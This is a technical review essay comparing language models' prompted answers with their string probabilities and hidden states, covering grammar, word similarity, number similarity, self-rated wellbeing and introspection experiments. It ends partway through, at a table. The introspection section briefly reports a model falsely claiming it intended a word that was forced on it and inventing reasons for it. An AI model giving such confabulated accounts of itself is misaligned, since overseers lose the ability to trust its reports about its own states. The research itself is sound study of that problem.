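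The table shows how well OLMo models' answers correlated with the probabilities assigned by their twins and by OLMo models of another size. It also shows how the correlation changed when the answers and probabilities came from the same model.

| Items | Correlation with other OLMo models | Change for the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Contested grammar pairs | 0.145 | −0.011 |
| All grammar pairs | 0.362 | +0.001 |
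| Wikipedia | 0.354 | +0.007 |
| News | 0.395 | +0.003 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | +0.006 |
| Random words | 0.180 | +0.008 |

None of the changes is statistically significant. Across all 21 models, a model's answers fit its own probabilities slightly better than those of unrelated models, by 0.03 on the contested grammar pairs. That advantage disappeared once the analysis accounted for how similar the models' probabilities were. The largest models showed no special advantage either. Song and colleagues conclude that the answers contain information about language, but none specific to the model giving them.

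The twin comparison can't rule out privileged access, however, because even a strong form of it would produce only a tiny advantage. Suppose a model's answers depend only on its own probabilities and random noise, and correlate with those probabilities at 0.36. If its twin's probabilities correlate with its own at 0.98, the answers should correlate with the twin's at 0.36 × 0.98, or about 0.353. Complete dependence would then produce an advantage of only 0.007, about as large as the insignificant differences in the table. The comparison with less similar models allows a larger advantage, but relies on a statistical adjustment for similarity.

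Song and colleagues acknowledge that their result is null and that other models or settings might give different results. Research on other kinds of self-report is divided. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets earlier experiments as signs of privileged access, while *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well as they fit the models that wrote them.

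### When the prompted answer is the better one

Song and colleagues also found that models below 70 billion parameters judged grammar more accurately by direct measurement of probabilities, while models of 70 billion or more did better when prompted. When the two methods disagreed about a minimal pair in the large models, the prompted answer was more often correct. A prompted answer that doesn't match the probabilities can therefore be right about English, although it may still be wrong about which sentence the model would write.

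Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a much larger advantage for prompting in some newer models. The study tested whether models prefer stress on the right word, marked by capitals, italics or similar devices. For example, the answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?" should stress "senator", not "book". All 17 models scored above chance when their probabilities were measured directly, and small ones did worse when prompted. But Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters chose correctly 95.3% of the time with one prompt and 91.7% with another, well above its direct score.

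Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely add such markings unless asked, which makes the probabilities of marked sentences less informative. To test this, he replaced the usual markings with random strings of punctuation. Direct measurement lost more accuracy than prompts that offered a choice of two sentences, and the number of cases in which such a prompt did significantly better than direct measurement rose from five to twelve. The result supports his prediction but does not establish the mechanism. Both sentences in a pair contain a marked word, so a generally low probability of marking words would lower the probabilities of both sentences and largely cancel out when they are compared. The explanation works only if the probability of marking varies from word to word.

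Prompting can also help with languages that are scarce in the training data. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports that prompts written in such a language recovered grammatical knowledge that direct measurement missed, which fits Hu and Levy's result in Chinese. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that prompting gave higher scores on scalar inferences, such as understanding "some" as "not all". But it counted every "true" response as correct, so a general tendency to answer "true" could have raised the scores.

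### A replication in Ukrainian

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 open models on 1,444 Ukrainian minimal pairs. It compared prompting with direct measurement of probabilities only in the four models that, when prompted, chose the same sentence in both orders on more than 60% of pairs, and found a small gap in accuracy. Three of the four showed no significant difference, and Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters did slightly better by direct measurement, at 76.6% against 73.1%.

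Equal accuracy doesn't show that two methods agree, because they can make the same number of mistakes on different pairs. Based on the published figures for Gemma, its two methods disagreed on 17.3% of pairs, which gives a kappa of about 0.54. That is roughly double the value Song and colleagues found, but still far from perfect agreement.

The study also found that ten of the 19 models almost always gave the same label whichever sentence it stood for. Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that prompted scores for such models measure a preference for a position rather than knowledge of grammar. This is true of the printed answers but too strong for scores averaged over both orders. The base version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters chose the same sentence in both orders on only 19% of pairs, yet its averaged score favoured the correct sentence on 84.6%. A constant preference for one label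 cancels out in the average, so it alone would leave accuracy near 50%. The label probabilities therefore contained information about grammar that the printed answers did not show.

### Are probabilities the right standard?

All these comparisons judge prompted answers by whether they match string probability. The main objection is that a sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to grammar. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", because people seldom write about more than one moon. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) uses this example in a formal defence of minimal pairs.

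Their model separates the message a writer wants to express from any error made in expressing it. Let P(m) be the probability of the message, ε the small chance of an error, and K the number of different errors possible. The correct sentence then has a probability of about P(m)(1 − ε), and a version with one particular error has about P(m)ε(1 − ε)/K. Dividing the first by the second gives

P(correct) / P(incorrect) ≈ K/ε

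The message no longer affects the comparison, so the comparison reflects only the error. Real pairs come close to this ideal when both sentences clearly express the same message. "The moon emerge" and "The moons emerge" don't clearly share a message, because the first is more likely to be a faulty version of "The moon emerges" than of "The moons emerge".

Critics reply that if probability reflected grammar, some cut-off should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences without any pairing. Hu and colleagues found no cut-off that worked well. A randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, although the same models scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% of minimal pairs. Dividing by sentence length helped somewhat, as did a score that also corrects for how common each word is. Hu and colleagues argue that their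 model predicts this overlap in scores, because unpaired sentences have very different messages. The defence is convincing, but it limits direct measurement to closely matched pairs.

Even within pairs, correcting for length can reduce accuracy. Standard Ukrainian uses a special form of a name when addressing someone, and this form is on average about half a token longer than the ordinary one. The models gave the standard form the higher probability in only 15.3% of pairs. Dividing by the number of tokens raised this to 32.3%, but it lowered accuracy on simple subject-verb agreement from 95.1% to 88.6%. For several other expressions, Babarytskyi and colleagues attribute the models' errors to non-standard forms that are common in everyday Ukrainian. In such cases, the probability can accurately describe the model but be a poor guide to the official rules.

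Instruction tuning raises a different problem because it trains a model on replies rather than on text in general. In the Ukrainian study, five of six models became less accurate by direct measurement after instruction tuning. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters fell from 68.4% to 57.8%. The tuning may have damaged the model's knowledge of grammar, or it may have changed the kind of text it tends to write. String probabilities alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Pasternak measured each sentence as part of a chat model's reply. This is closer to how people use such models, but it gives the probability of a reply, not of the sentence by itself.

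Pasternak also questions whether a single standard is needed. A model takes in a sentence when it answers a question about it and produces the sentence when it writes, and the two tasks may draw on different knowledge. On this view, prompts test something like comprehension, while probabilities measure something like production. Disagreement between them would not mean that either method is flawed, but a prompted answer would still be a poor substitute for directly measuring what the model would write.

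Hidden states provide a third measurement. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, built simple probes that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using the last-layer vector at the closing punctuation mark. To check whether the probes were just detecting probability, they built some from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should have failed on new sentences, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any of the 25 models. Grammaticality can therefore be read from hidden states separately from string probability, so a prompted answer that contradicts a model's probabilities could still match its hidden states.

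## Do similarity answers agree with the geometry of hidden states?

A model's answers about similarity can be compared with its hidden states, just as its answers about grammar can be compared with string probabilities. Schiekiera and colleagues used RSA to compare similarity answers with hidden states in eight open, instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They tested 5,000 common English nouns, so the results are only indirect evidence about what a model says when comparing two sentences.

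### From millions of choices to one table

The models did two tasks from psychology. In *forced choice*, a model received a cue word and 16 candidates, and picked the two candidates most similar or closely related to the cue. The prompt included an example with the cue "dog", candidates such as "banana", "violin", "cat" and "leash", and the answer "cat, leash". For each cue, a program randomly split the other 4,999 nouns into 313 groups, so every noun was a candidate exactly once. In *free association*, the model received only the cue and wrote five single-word associations, 126 times per cue with random sampling. The eight models completed about 12.5 million trials of forced choice and 5 million of free association.

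Neither task requests a similarity rating. Instead, "dog" and "puppy" count as similar if the model gives the same responses to both. For each task, Schiekiera and colleagues made a table with a row for every cue and a column for every response, and filled it with counts. Some responses are popular with all cues, so they replaced each count with a score called positive pointwise mutual information:

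PPMI(cue, response) = max(0, log [P(cue, response) / (P(cue) × P(response))])

If "leash" makes up 0.3% of the responses to "dog" but 0.1% of all responses, the ratio is 3 and the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A response that is no more common after a cue than overall scores zero. The behavioural similarity of two cues is the cosine between their rows of scores.

For the hidden-state table, the researchers placed each noun in a text, took the vectors at the noun's tokens after every layer and subtracted the average vector of the whole vocabulary. They calculated cosines between the nouns' vectors and correlated them with the behavioural similarities over 500,000 sampled pairs of nouns. For reference, they used three other tables, based on FastText (an older set of fixed word vectors), BERT, and the hidden states of the other seven models, averaged over all their layers.

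| Compared with a model's hidden states | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Other models' hidden states | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

These figures are averages over models, layers and four kinds of surrounding text. A model's forced choices match its hidden states much better than generic word vectors do, so the choices contain information about the geometry. But the hidden states of other models match it better still. For example, the hidden states of seven other models are a better guide to how Llama arranges 5,000 nouns than 1.5 million of Llama's own answers.

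### The yardstick moves too

The hidden-state table depends on the text around the noun. The researchers tried 50 natural sentences per noun and averaged the resulting vectors. They also tried a question about the word's meaning and the instructions for each of the two tasks.

| Text around the noun | Forced choice | Free association | Other models' hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 natural sentences | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
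| Question about meaning | 0.43 | 0.18 | about 0.80 |
| Forced-choice instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 | about 0.80 |
| Free-association instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 | about 0.80 |

Only the first row uses text without an instruction or question, and it shows the weakest agreement. A simple explanation is that a fixed prompt holds everything but the noun constant, whereas 50 sentences add different topics and different senses of the word. The details don't fit well with the alternative explanation that task instructions raise agreement artificially by putting the model into the state from which it later answers. Forced-choice answers match the hidden states equally well under the instructions for the other task, and nearly as well under a question about meaning. The prompts also raise the correlation with other models, by about the same proportion as the correlation with forced choice.

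The averages also hide opposite effects in different models. When forced-choice instructions replaced natural sentences, agreement rose from 0.08 to 0.44 in Qwen2.5, stayed almost level in Llama 3.1 (0.52 and 0.53), and fell from 0.46 to 0.35 in Mistral 7B. Researchers who report how closely a model's answers match its hidden states therefore have to specify which hidden states they used. The layer matters too, because Qwen2.5's 0.08 is an average over layers, and its best layer reached 0.41 with the same sentences.

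### What a model's own answers add

As with grammar, much of the agreement could come from facts about English that every model learns. Schiekiera and colleagues tested this with a regression that predicted a model's hidden-state similarities from FastText, BERT and the other models, then added the model's own behaviour as a predictor. They fitted the regression on 80% of the nouns and tested it on pairs of the remaining 20%.

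Adding the model's own answers, from both kinds of behaviour, to the regression raised the share of variation it explained in the held-out similarities from 56.9% to 58.7%, a gain of 0.018 in R².

The paper's main text and appendix both give slightly larger gains, 0.022 for forced choice and 0.002 for free association, which do not fit a total of 0.018. The 0.022 probably averages the gains at the best layers, while the 0.018 averages over all layers. For Gemma 2 with natural sentences, the paper reports a gain of 0.159, which matches the rise at the best layer (from 0.33 to 0.49), whereas the average over layers rose only from 0.30 to 0.43. When the researchers did not subtract the average vector, the reported gain from forced choice shrank to 0.004 but stayed positive in every model.

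Nearly all of the gain comes from the natural sentences. Based on the rounded figures for each model, behaviour added about 0.06 to R² in that condition and less than 0.01 in the other three. This is encouraging for anyone interested in prompt-free hidden states, but the reason for the gain is unclear. The choices may capture something about the model that other models' hidden states miss, or the other models may be a poorer guide in that condition, in which case any good measure of word similarity would have helped. The near-twin control that Song and colleagues used for grammar would help distinguish these explanations. If another model's forced choices raised R² just as much, the gain would not be specific to the model.

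Forced choices differ reliably between models. A simple classifier identified which of the eight models had produced a noun's pattern of similarities 99.96% of the time, compared with 58.7% for free association and 12.5% by chance. But these differences need not come from how the models arrange meanings, since models also differ in how well they follow the answer format. After repeated attempts to correct invalid answers, Mistral 7B followed it in 86.8% of trials and rnj-1 in 99.0%.

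### Why forced choice recovers more

Both tasks yielded about 600 usable responses per cue, so the amount of data does not explain the difference between 0.43 and 0.18. The tasks differ in how many distinct words those responses contain. In forced choice, the model picks about 610 different nouns for each cue from the same list of 4,999. Two random selections of that size would share about 74 nouns (610 × 610 / 4,999), so the overlap between two cues can vary gradually above or below that level. In free association, the vocabulary is open, but the 126 runs mostly repeat the same words, leaving only about 22 different words per cue. "Dog" and "bank" usually share no words, nor do "dog" and "violin", so both pairs get a similarity of exactly zero even if one pair is closer in the hidden states.

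Forced choice avoids these zeros because the model must always pick two words for "dog", even from a group where no word has an obvious connection to dogs. These choices reveal weak relations that the model would never produce unprompted.

A second analysis supports this account. Schiekiera and colleagues compared each noun's nearest neighbours in the two tables. Among the five nearest, forced choice shared 19.7% with the hidden states and free association shared 18.1%. Among the 200 nearest, the overlap for forced choice rose to 28.5%, while the overlap for free association was highest at five. Free association therefore finds a word's closest neighbours about as well as forced choice does, but it doesn't order the rest. Those distant pairs dominate the correlation because they make up nearly all the pairs drawn from 5,000 nouns.

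The results of compressing the tables support the same conclusion. When the researchers reduced the free-association table to a few hundred dimensions, which merges rare responses with related ones, it agreed better with the hidden states. Compressing the forced-choice table made little difference.

Sparsity may be only part of the explanation, because the two prompts also differ in what they ask for. Forced choice asks for similar or related words, while free association asks for whatever comes to mind first. A leash is associated with a dog but isn't much like one. Keeping the question fixed and varying only the number of possible responses would separate the two causes. In forced choice, random shuffling also affects which choices two cues share, since "leash" may appear alongside "collar" when the cue is "dog" but alongside "banana" when it is "puppy".

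### When an odd answer matches the inside

Strange answers are not always a fault of prompting, and models' similarity ratings of numbers are one example. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tried to explain the ratings with two distances.

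One is numerical. It follows the finding that people distinguish large numbers less finely than small ones:

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

Apart from a tiny constant that handles zero, this equals 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. The other measure, which can disagree sharply with the first, is *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turn one string of digits into the other.

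| Pair | Numerical distance | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 785 and 791 | 0.008 | 2 |
| 785 and 685 | 0.127 | 1 |

On average, numerical distance alone accounted for 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone for 21%, and the two together for 73%. The ratings therefore reflected both the numbers' values and their digits. Writing each number as int(785), which marks it as an integer in programming, lowered edit distance's share to 16%. Writing str(785), which marks it as a string of characters, raised that share to 31%, though the ratings still reflected both distances with either label.

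To look for the same mixture inside a model, Marjieh and colleagues trained two linear probes on hidden states of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, one to predict numerical distance and the other to predict edit distance. The number probe's output correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance, and the spelling probe's at 0.65 with edit distance. Each probe's output also correlated with the other distance more than the overlap between the two distances would explain. The true distances correlate at 0.27, so if the number probe's errors were unrelated to spelling, its output would correlate with edit distance at about 0.92 × 0.27, or 0.25. The actual correlation was 0.39. The same reasoning predicts a correlation of 0.17 between the spelling probe's output and numerical distance, and the actual one was 0.53. The odd ratings therefore reflect a mixture of the two distances in the hidden states.

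That conclusion needs a qualification, because the probes read the last token of the rating question, just before the model's answer. By then the model has processed both numbers and the request to compare them, so the hidden state may contain a comparison that the question prompted. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) provides better evidence about the numbers alone. Cacioli placed numbers in plain sentences such as "The number 47 is a quantity" and read the vectors at the numbers. Size on a logarithmic scale accounted for 55–63% of the variation in distances between these vectors, and digit count for another 8–15%. Digit count is a much cruder feature than edit distance, but its contribution shows that the written form of a number affects its vector even without a question about similarity.

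The models' similarity ratings were a poor guide to how they used numbers. In another test by Marjieh and colleagues, models were given a target concentration, such as 785 parts per million, and had to choose the closer of two test tubes, such as 685 and 791. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters wrongly chose the number with the more similar spelling 11.4% of the time, and GPT-4o did so only 0.02% of the time. Yet edit distance alone accounted for about 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and 11% in Llama's. GPT-4o may have made so few of these mistakes because the unit of measurement made clear that the digits stood for a quantity.

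Answers can also miss information that the hidden states contain. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models answered correctly 50–70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Linear probes on the hidden states at the end of such questions identified the larger number in 94–99% of pairs. Part of this gap arises because the probes were trained on the task, while the models saw only one example. Two of the models almost always named the second number, apparently copying the pattern of the example. After fine-tuning on the task, the models answered correctly 91.6% of the time on average, so their original failures are weak evidence about how they represent size.

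### What a correlation of 0.43 supports

A correlation of 0.43 means that two tables have about 18% of their variance in common (0.43²). It is easier to judge as a bet. Take two random pairs of nouns and ask which pair is more alike. If both sets of scores follow a joint bell curve with correlation r, the two tables give the same answer with probability

½ + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.43 this is 64%, compared with 50% by chance. For the correlation of 0.74 with other models' hidden states, it is 77%. Forced choices therefore support broad statements about how a model arranges its vocabulary, such as which groups of words lie close together, but a claim about a particular pair would often be wrong.

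Some of the shortfall is noise. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) sets out a standard correction, which divides the correlation between two tables by how well each agrees with a repeat of itself:

corrected r = r / √(r₁ × r₂)

The true agreement between forced choices and hidden states is probably higher than 0.43, but estimating how much higher would take a second round of forced choice with new shuffles, and the study used only one shuffle per cue. As a hypothetical example, if the second round correlated at 0.7 with the first, and hidden states from new sentences correlated at 0.9 with the old ones, the corrected figure would be 0.43/√(0.7 × 0.9), or 0.54.

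The correlation is also specific to a method that pools and reweights hundreds of choices per noun. A single rating of the dog and puppy sentences isn't averaged in this way, and Suresh and colleagues found with GPT-3 that ratings can match a model's vectors less well than its answers about features do. There is no reason to expect 0.43 to carry over to one prompted answer about one pair of sentences.

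### Did the geometry produce the answers?

Even a perfect correlation would leave open whether the model uses these distances when it answers. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, examined the problem in linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose one layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁ and the next multiplies the result by W₂. For any invertible matrix M,

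W₂W₁x = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)x

The network on the right gives the same output for every input, but its hidden vectors are MW₁x instead of W₁x. If M stretches one dimension tenfold, the distances between the vectors change greatly while the outputs stay the same. They conclude that RSA tracks what such networks compute only when some constraint, such as a requirement to keep weights small or resist noise, allows only one table of similarities. Language models are not linear, and training may well impose such constraints, but the result shows that shared geometry does not in general imply shared computation.

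A feature can also dominate the geometry without mattering more to the task. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared small networks trained on known pairs of tasks and found that RSA can mislead when some features account for more of the variance than others. In language models, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found that a Qwen and a Llama model arranged 21 emotions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.81, although they scored very differently on tests of compliance. This is a weaker example, because there is little reason to expect the distances between emotions to determine whether a model gives in to a user.

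Changing the hidden states and measuring how the answers change tests directly whether the answers depend on the geometry. Cacioli did this for comparisons such as "three dozen" with "twenty-eight". He found the direction along which Llama 3's hidden states vary with size, pushed the states along it and measured the change in the probability of each answer. At layer 5, where the orderly arrangement of numbers was still weak, the push shifted the probability by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times the effect of a push in a random direction. Layer 23 had the clearest arrangement, so RSA would single it out, but the push there had only 1.2 times the effect of a random one.

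The contrast was much smaller in Mistral, at 2.9 and 2.3 times a random push, and later layers may use size in ways that a push along one direction cannot reveal. The same kind of experiment is still needed for word meanings. Schiekiera and colleagues propose altering or removing particular activations and checking whether forced choices shift as the geometry predicts. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* offers a suitable task, in which a model decides which of two items is more like a third, either in size or in kind. If moving the hidden states towards size made the model choose by size when the question stayed the same, that would be evidence that the geometry affects the answers, which a correlation cannot establish.

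## Does a question about an internal state report it or change it?

Changing a model's hidden states and seeing its answer change can show that the answer depends on hidden states, but not which ones. A model asked about a text computes hidden states for both the text and the question before answering. A prompt-free readout uses only the text's states. A prompted answer is a good substitute for that readout only if it preserves the relevant information from the text's states.

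### What a question adds

In GPT-2 small, appending "Is this sentence about an animal?" to "The dog ate the bone." adds seven tokens and 84 hidden states. The original sentence's 72 hidden states don't change, because no position uses information from later ones. But the model computes its answer from the last layer's vector at the question mark, which is one of the 84 new states.

The sentence influences that vector through attention. At position t, an attention head forms a weighted average over all positions up to t:

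output at t = Σ aₜᵢ vᵢ  (i = 1, …, t)

Here vᵢ is a vector that the head computes from the hidden state at position i, and the weights aₜᵢ add up to 1. At the question mark, t is 13. Positions 1 to 6 contribute information from the dog sentence, and positions 7 to 13 from the question. The hidden states at the question's positions also contain some information from the sentence, so the sentence contributes indirectly through them as well. The answer can reflect the sentence's states only to the extent that these averages carry the relevant information forward.

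A question at the end of a text therefore changes the state from which the model continues, but not the states of the text itself. Words placed before a text have a larger effect, because every vector in the text can draw on them. A similarity question always has this effect, because it puts one sentence before the other. If the dog sentence comes first in the prompt, the vectors for "The puppy chewed the bone." differ from those the sentence would have alone.

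### Ratings before and after the question

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, measured how well a rating matches the states that came before the question. Eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 27 billion parameters each held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. The researchers tracked four directions in the models' hidden states, which they labeled wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

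A model answers neutral questions under an instruction to be happy and again under an instruction to be sad. The wellbeing direction is the difference between the model's average hidden states in the two conditions, scaled so that a few highly variable entries do not dominate. The probe score of any later hidden state is its dot product with this direction.

After each turn, the researchers added a message asking the model to rate how happy it was "right now, from 0 to 9", then deleted the question and answer before continuing the conversation. They used the average of the digits weighted by the probability the model gave each one, Σ i × p(i), instead of the digit it printed. In one conversation, the model printed 5 and this average was 5.29.

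They then compared the ratings with probe scores from the model's previous reply, the token at which it began its rating, and the token at which it began its next ordinary reply in the conversation without the question. The table shows how many standard deviations the rating rose for each standard deviation increase in the probe score, averaged over the eight models and adjusted for drift over the turns.

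| State | Previous reply, before the question | Start of the rating | Start of the next ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The ratings matched the probe scores after the question much better than the scores before it. In the combinations of model and state with a significant positive association, scores from before the question explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in ratings, and scores from after it explained 13.6%. These averages cover different combinations (13 before and 19 after), but the difference remains across all 32, at 1.0% and 8.4%. For three of the four states (wellbeing, interest and focus), average ratings rose over the ten turns while average probe scores before the question fell.

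Questions also shifted the probe scores, by a median of 3.1 standard deviations between the start of the rating and the start of the next ordinary reply. More seriously, they changed the order of the scores, which a uniform shift would have left intact. Scores at the start of consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but those at the start of the rating correlated at only 0.12 with those at the start of the next reply. The spread of the scores also typically fell to a fifth of its usual size, so very different conversations ended up in similar states.

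This shift seems to have little to do with feelings. A question about the length of the previous reply moved the scores just as far, again by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and on average in the same direction. All the questions required a bare number as the answer, while the user's ordinary messages called for a few sentences of prose, so part of the shift may reflect that the model is about to print a digit. Asking the same questions but having the model answer in free text would show how large that part is.

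Another possible explanation for the stronger match after the question is that the probe detects the coming rating itself, because it reads the vector at the start of the rating, from which the model computes the probabilities of the digits. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge this possibility. It does not affect the weak match before the question, which is the result that matters to anyone who treats a rating as a measurement of an earlier state.

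### Which states the rating depends on

To test for a causal link, Martorell and Bianchi added the probe direction to the hidden states during the conversation, the question and the rating. This *steering* moved the rating the expected way in 25 of 32 cases and the opposite way in two. On average, ratings differed by 0.9 to 2.1 points on the 0–9 scale between steering down and steering up by the same amount.

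A control weakens this result. In the two smallest Llama models, the researchers also pushed by the same amount along 20 random directions. The probe direction changed the rating more than every random direction did in only four of eight cases. In the 1-billion-parameter model, one random direction moved the focus rating by almost four points, while the focus probe direction hardly moved it.

Another experiment, run only on the 3-billion-parameter Llama, compared steering before and after the question began. Steering only the previous reply barely changed the rating, although it shifted the probe score in that reply by 9 to 16 standard deviations. Steering the whole conversation up to the question had a clear effect only for focus, where it produced 29% of the full change. Steering from the question onwards produced 68–104% of the full change. In this model, the rating therefore depended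 mostly on states that the question had created. One small model is weak evidence for a general claim, but no other experiment in the study tests the point as directly.

Putting the question in the past tense, by asking how the model had felt while writing its last reply, raised the association with the earlier state only slightly, by at most 0.05.

Other kinds of report may preserve more of the earlier state. Martorell and Bianchi cite a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which models stated their confidence in an answer. The stated confidence came from a representation that the model had formed while writing the answer and kept until it was asked for its confidence. Researchers therefore need to test separately, for each kind of question, whether the response reflects an earlier state.

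### Ratings that match the wrong state

A useful rating of wellbeing should match the wellbeing probe better than the other probes. Even after the question, the rating matched its own probe best in only nine of 32 cases, and choosing among the four probes at random would give eight. A test that also used the size of the differences found that ratings matched the right probe slightly better than the others. The clearest failure was the 8-billion-parameter Llama, whose wellbeing ratings had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe.

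The ratings also depended little on whose state the question named. A model's rating of itself was associated with its rating of "the assistant" at 0.31 to 0.44, and with its rating of the user at 0.27 to 0.38. Larger models' ratings distinguished the model from the user somewhat better, but neither the match with the state before the question nor the preference for the right probe improved with size.

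Bad probes could produce the same pattern, so Martorell and Bianchi checked their probes in two ways. Another language model compared replies steered in opposite directions and picked the intended one 63–97% of the time. When they told a model to reply as happily or as sadly as possible, with equivalent instructions for the other states, the probe separated the two replies significantly in 31 of 32 cases. The probes clearly detect something relevant, but they may measure the emotion a text expresses rather than a state of the model separate from its text. The study also used a single wording for each state and compressed the models' weights to 4 bits, which could affect both probes and ratings.

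### Can a model detect a change in its own states?

Models that rate happiness poorly may still be able to report other internal states. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by putting a known state into the model and asking about it, a method called *concept injection*. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded the hidden state just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread." and subtracted the average hidden state for other words. He then added this vector to the hidden states while the model answered a prompt that explained that a researcher might inject thoughts and asked whether the model detected one.

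A trial counted as a success only if the model first reported the injection and then named the concept. If it had written the concept's name first, it could have inferred the injection from the strange word in its own output. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

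On most trials, the model failed to detect the injected concept or to name it correctly, and base models did no better than their false alarms would predict. When the prompt asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without mentioning injections, two of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model's answer depends on states that precede the question. He forced the model to reply with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. If he had injected the vector for "bread" before the forced word, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the forced word did not have this effect. The answer therefore depended on states from before the question,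 whereas the happiness ratings mostly did not. But when the model said it had intended the word, that was false, because it had not chosen the word.

### Clues in the input

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that models can pass many tests of self-knowledge without consulting their internal states. They re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, which gave a model example sentences with labels computed from its own hidden states and asked it to predict the labels of new sentences. Models did this well above chance. But the labels also depended on the sentences' content, so a model could have learned the pattern from the text.

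To test this, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the tokens' input vectors, which are fixed for each token and contain no information from the model's later processing. The classifier matched or beat the models on labels based on the main direction of variation in the hidden states.

The same happened in a test about conflicting beliefs. A prompt might claim that Rome is the capital of France, and the model had to predict which of three categories described how strongly its hidden states favoured Paris or Rome. The table gives the accuracy of each model's predictions and of a classifier that received only the input vectors for "France" and "Rome".

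| Predicted strength | Llama 3 70B | Classifier | Gemma 3 27B | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer (Paris) | 46% | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Claim in the prompt (Rome) | 54% | 55% | 42% | 50% |

These comparisons show that the original results don't require access to hidden states, but not that the models lack it. Singh and colleagues also shuffled the labels before computing a direction from them, to remove the link with meaning. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. This is consistent with a lack of access, but an arbitrary direction in a space of thousands of dimensions may also be hard to learn from examples even with access.

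Concept injection avoids clues in the text, because the text is the same with and without the injection. But Singh and colleagues objected that the model may detect only that something is odd. They added trials in which they injected nothing and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with X and that everything it wanted to say related to X. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced the basic pattern of Lindsey's results, but they often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When asked to choose between an injection, a manipulation of the text and neither, Llama's accuracy was near chance and Qwen mostly chose "neither".

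The models could not identify where the unusual state had come from. This counts against reading "I detect an injected thought" literally, but a model could detect a state correctly and misidentify its cause, just as a person can notice a headache without knowing what caused it. Singh and colleagues accept that recognising a state and recognising its source are separate abilities. Their stricter requirement is a *second-order* representation, which represents another of the model's states. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state vector has an unusually large norm would detect many injections without representing anything about that state.

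*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed the clues from a related test of whether models can control their internal states. A model repeated one sentence for 50 turns. After each repetition, it received a score computed from its hidden states by a rule it was not told. Since the words could not change, it could raise the score only by changing its hidden states. Four models showed small effects that varied between models and datasets. In the sentiment test, the hidden states drifted in the positive direction even when the scores were random, so the drift alone was not evidence of control.

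### Evidence from inside the models

Several studies from autumn 2026 look for the mechanisms behind such reports. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a report can depend on a particular earlier state. The researchers gave three open models a prompt with ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one token or at none, and asked for the label of the affected token. They read the answer from the probabilities of the first output token, so it could not depend on text the model had already generated.

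| Model | Named the right token after an injection | Answered "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

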